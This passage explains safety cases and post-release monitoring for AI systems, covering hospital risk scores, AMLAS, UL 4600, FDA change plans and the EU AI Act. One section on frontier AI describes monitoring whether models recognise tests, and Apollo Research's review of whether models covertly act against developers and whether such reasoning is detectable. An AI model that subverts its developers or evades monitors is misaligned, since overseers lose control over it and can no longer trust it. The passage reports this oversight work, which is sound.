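| The supplier has not changed the model | Version number, and a daily run of fixed test cases | Any unexplained difference | Stop using the new version until the hospital has tested it |

If the alarm is set at 27 or fewer catches in a batch of 50, chance alone will set it off in about 3% of batches when the catch rate is still 67.5%. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the alarm will go off in about 76% of batches. A hospital with 50 such patients a month would probably notice that fall within a month or two.

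An alarm means that the hospital has less reason to believe that patients are safe, though it does not prove that they are in danger. The response must either restore the lost evidence of safety or stop staff from relying on the score. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends that a surveillance plan also define the patient groups that matter and the smallest sample that gives a stable estimate, and recommends monthly reviews for routine monitoring.

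### AMLAS and UL 4600

Engineers use AMLAS, the method from Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, to build a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument. Early in the process, engineers turn a requirement on the whole system into one they can test on the model. For example, "Identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away" becomes a rule that the box the model draws around a person may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits.

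In the last stage, the team must monitor the main assumptions during use and prepare a response for when one fails. For example, if a pedestrian detector's safety case assumes daylight, the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

One of the method's examples shows how a design can depend on an unstated assumption. A detector is right in 80% of camera frames, and the car acts on the majority result from several frames. If errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time. But a pedestrian in a dark coat may be hard to see in all five, and then taking a majority helps very little. The safety case should therefore include a test on whole sequences of frames.

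AMLAS covers the period after release in less detail. It requires the case to show that the component's observed behaviour continues to meet the safety requirements, but refers readers elsewhere for ways to show this. It also concentrates on models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before release.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, puts more emphasis on linking the safety case to live data. It lists topics that the developer's safety case has to cover and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark such as a number of miles without a crash. Developers also attach safety performance indicators to their claims. If a developer claims that its car always leaves cyclists 1.5 m of room, the indicator counts the times it passes closer, and one close pass shows that the claim is false even if nobody was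 hurt.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for its most advanced models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The document's guidelines covered only training by reinforcement learning, not later use of a model by staff or customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They recommended storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, measuring how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects a serious problem.

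By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes. It reviews safety before each wider stage of use and judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. According to the announcement quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions:

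1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claims depend on one another. If subversive reasoning could escape detection, a record with no attempts at subversion would be weak evidence that none had occurred. It therefore makes sense to examine the fourth claim first, especially since the UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

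Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions.

### Criticisms of safety cases

A team that sets out to show that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection to safety cases in 2011. The problem had already occurred with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire in flight in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

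One remedy is to have a separate reviewer argue against release and to give that reviewer the authority to delay it. Some critics would go further and replace the safety case with a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea.

Safety cases also take a lot of paperwork. Following AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a single pedestrian-detection component. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that exists only to approve a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

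Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. In their view, AI developers use the name but leave out much of the method. These developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design. This is a good account of how a safety case should work, but it does not show that a company in a hurry to release a product would use one that way. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the criticism about testing only finished models, because they start with training.

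There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Nuclear power and aviation have good safety records, but they also have inspectors, accident investigators and decades of operating data, so their records do not show what the safety cases contributed. Researchers could run a narrower test by planting errors in safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find. Until there is better evidence, the strongest reason to write a safety case is that, as in the hospital example, it makes people state the assumptions they then need to monitor.

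### Why an update can void the evidence

Evidence for one version of a model does not automatically support a modified one, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns hospitals. AMLAS therefore requires teams to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

Some of the old evidence may still be useful if the two versions nearly always agree. When each case has one correct answer, the new version can be wrong only if the old one was wrong too or the two disagree:

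new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose a team has shown with 95% confidence that the old version's error rate is below 1 in 10,000. It runs both versions on 30,000 new cases, which need no labels, and they never disagree. This shows, also with 95% confidence, that the rate of disagreement is below 1 in 10,000. The new version's error rate is therefore below 2 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the versions disagree in 3% of cases, the inequality can't establish such a strict limit, and the team needs new labels.

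### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. This slows down harmful updates and useful ones alike. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve specified changes in advance, as part of its decision on the device itself. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. Under it, a plan has three parts, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains:

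1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their likely effects.

The maker can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. The plan does not allow the device to keep learning on its own after release. It also does not allow the maker to sell the device for a new purpose or replace the model however it likes.

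In 2024 the FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve, which helps doctors recognise a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first version when these are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of the maker, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

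The plan required evidence that neither sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects) nor specificity (the share of other patients whom it correctly clears) had fallen by ten percentage points or more:

| | First version | Second version | Difference, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

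The second version passed. It detected three more of the 83 patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217. The ranges for both differences include zero, so the results do not show that it is better.

A ten-point margin is wide enough that a version that missed 50 more of every 1,000 patients with the disease could pass if the test was large enough. The plan does prevent losses from adding up over successive updates, because the maker compares each new version with the one the FDA originally authorised. If it compared each version only with the last, three updates that each lost five points could all pass and leave the device 15 points worse.

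Another weakness is that the test patients' scans date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison cannot show how well either version works with newer scanners. Reusing the same 300 patients to choose among future versions would weaken the comparison further. A hospital using the device should record which version produced each result and start a new baseline for its monitors when the version changes.

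### What the law requires

The rules differ between sectors in what they require after release and in how binding they are:

| Sector | Before release | After release | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | FDA authorisation, except for most low-risk devices | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Law |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Risk management, declared accuracy, conformity assessment | Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents | Law, with delayed start dates |
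| European aviation | Defined operating domain, evidence on data, training and verification | Recorded data and continuing safety assessment | Guidance and proposed rules |
| US banks | Validation by people independent of the developers | Regular monitoring and comparison of predictions with outcomes | Supervisory guidance |

In the US, the maker of a medical device usually has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction to the FDA, and a hospital has ten working days to report a death or serious injury. These duties begin only when someone connects the harm with the device. If a risk score misses a patient who then deteriorates, staff may attribute the decline to the illness alone. The reporting rules do not by themselves require anyone to measure the score's error rate in use.

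The FDA has been moving towards such measurement, but mostly through non-binding documents. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices discusses plans for detecting drift after release, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. On 30 September 2025 the agency asked for comments on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, as Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA's new quality-system rule, which is binding, took effect on 2 February 2026. It adopts the international standard ISO 13485, which covers how makers of all kinds of devices control design, suppliers and complaints.

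The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes credit scoring, emergency triage and many medical devices. Article 9 requires the maker to manage risks throughout the system's life. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions, but the Act sets no figure. Under Article 43, the system must pass a conformity assessment before sale, which an outside body carries out in some cases and the maker in others. Article 72 then requires the maker to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, under a written plan. This duty goes further than the US reporting rules because it applies even if nobody has reported harm. Article 73 sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting a serious incident.

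A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Like the FDA, the Act makes an exception for changes that the maker defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be, so a maker cannot be sure that a plan written for the FDA would be enough in Europe.

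Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the rules for listed uses such as credit scoring start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Makers should check the latest consolidated text before planning around either set of dates.

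**European aviation.** The AI Act leaves most aviation requirements to the sector's own rules. In 2024 the regulator, EASA, published a concept paper on machine learning that assists crews or works alongside them. In it, EASA asks applicants to define the operating domain, justify their data, verify the trained model and record data in service. The paper does not cover models that keep learning in flight. In November 2025 EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

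The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set the standard approach for US banks in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have models validated by people who had not built them, to monitor the models in use, and to compare predictions with actual outcomes. Banks had these responsibilities even when they bought a model from a supplier. A hospital that buys a risk score could sensibly take on the same responsibilities, whether or not the law requires it.

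### How far practice follows

Dolin and colleagues cite an earlier review for the finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a surveillance plan. The figure is good evidence that the public record rarely shows how a device will be monitored, but a poor measure of how many makers monitor their devices. It matches a result in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which examined the approval documents of 692 devices and found a prospective study for surveillance after release in 9.0% of cases, or about 62. A maker that monitors its device but does not describe such a study in these documents is counted in the other 91%, and a study that is described may never have taken place.

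Records of harm are also hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of devices cleared by July 2023 had reports of adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or people may seldom notice their errors. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's database of adverse events had many missing, vague and misleading entries, which is a reason to be cautious about these rates. The database also contains no information about a model's training data, so investigators cannot use it to check whether injured patients differed from those the model was trained on.

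Supplier secrecy adds to the problem. In the review by Muralidharan and colleagues, 81.6% of the approvals did not report the ages of the patients studied. Without those ages, a hospital cannot tell whether its own patients are older. The study of Fibresolve only outlines the new model, whose full design and training procedure are proprietary. A hospital can test a model without seeing inside it, but it needs notice of updates, a version number on every result and permission to keep the outputs. It is best able to negotiate these terms before it signs the contract.

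Makers and hospitals may each expect the other to do the monitoring. A maker knows the model and may supply hundreds of hospitals, but it seldom learns what happened to the patients. A hospital sees the outcomes but often cannot tell whether a fall in accuracy comes from its own data feed or from an update. Article 26 of the AI Act divides the work by requiring the user to monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, report risks and keep its logs for at least six months. The division also matters when patients are harmed. Liability may then extend beyond the clinician to the developer and the hospital, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024).

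Small hospitals have fewer staff for this work and fewer cases to learn from. In the worked example, the monitor needed 50 patients who had deteriorated. A hospital with five such patients a month would wait ten months for each result. Ten hospitals of that size could get a result every month by pooling their counts, but the average across them could hide a fault at a single hospital.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested an outside service of this kind on past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. Some of its authors work for the company that sells the service. The service analyses images inside each hospital and shares only totals. A hospital can therefore use it instead of building its own system, though someone there still has to respond to the alarms.

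The service tracked how often staff accepted the AI's findings, and at one site the rate rose over three months. Luis and colleagues suggest that staff were starting to rely too much on the AI. The rise could also mean that staff had learned when the AI was right. Measuring accuracy could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the study did not do this.

The trial also lost some of its evidence because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. At one trust, the researchers extracted the data too late, so they could report on the images and the AI's outputs only for the other trust. A hospital that deletes predictions after 30 days cannot check them against outcomes known only after 90 days, so it should choose a storage period longer than the label delay before it switches the system on.
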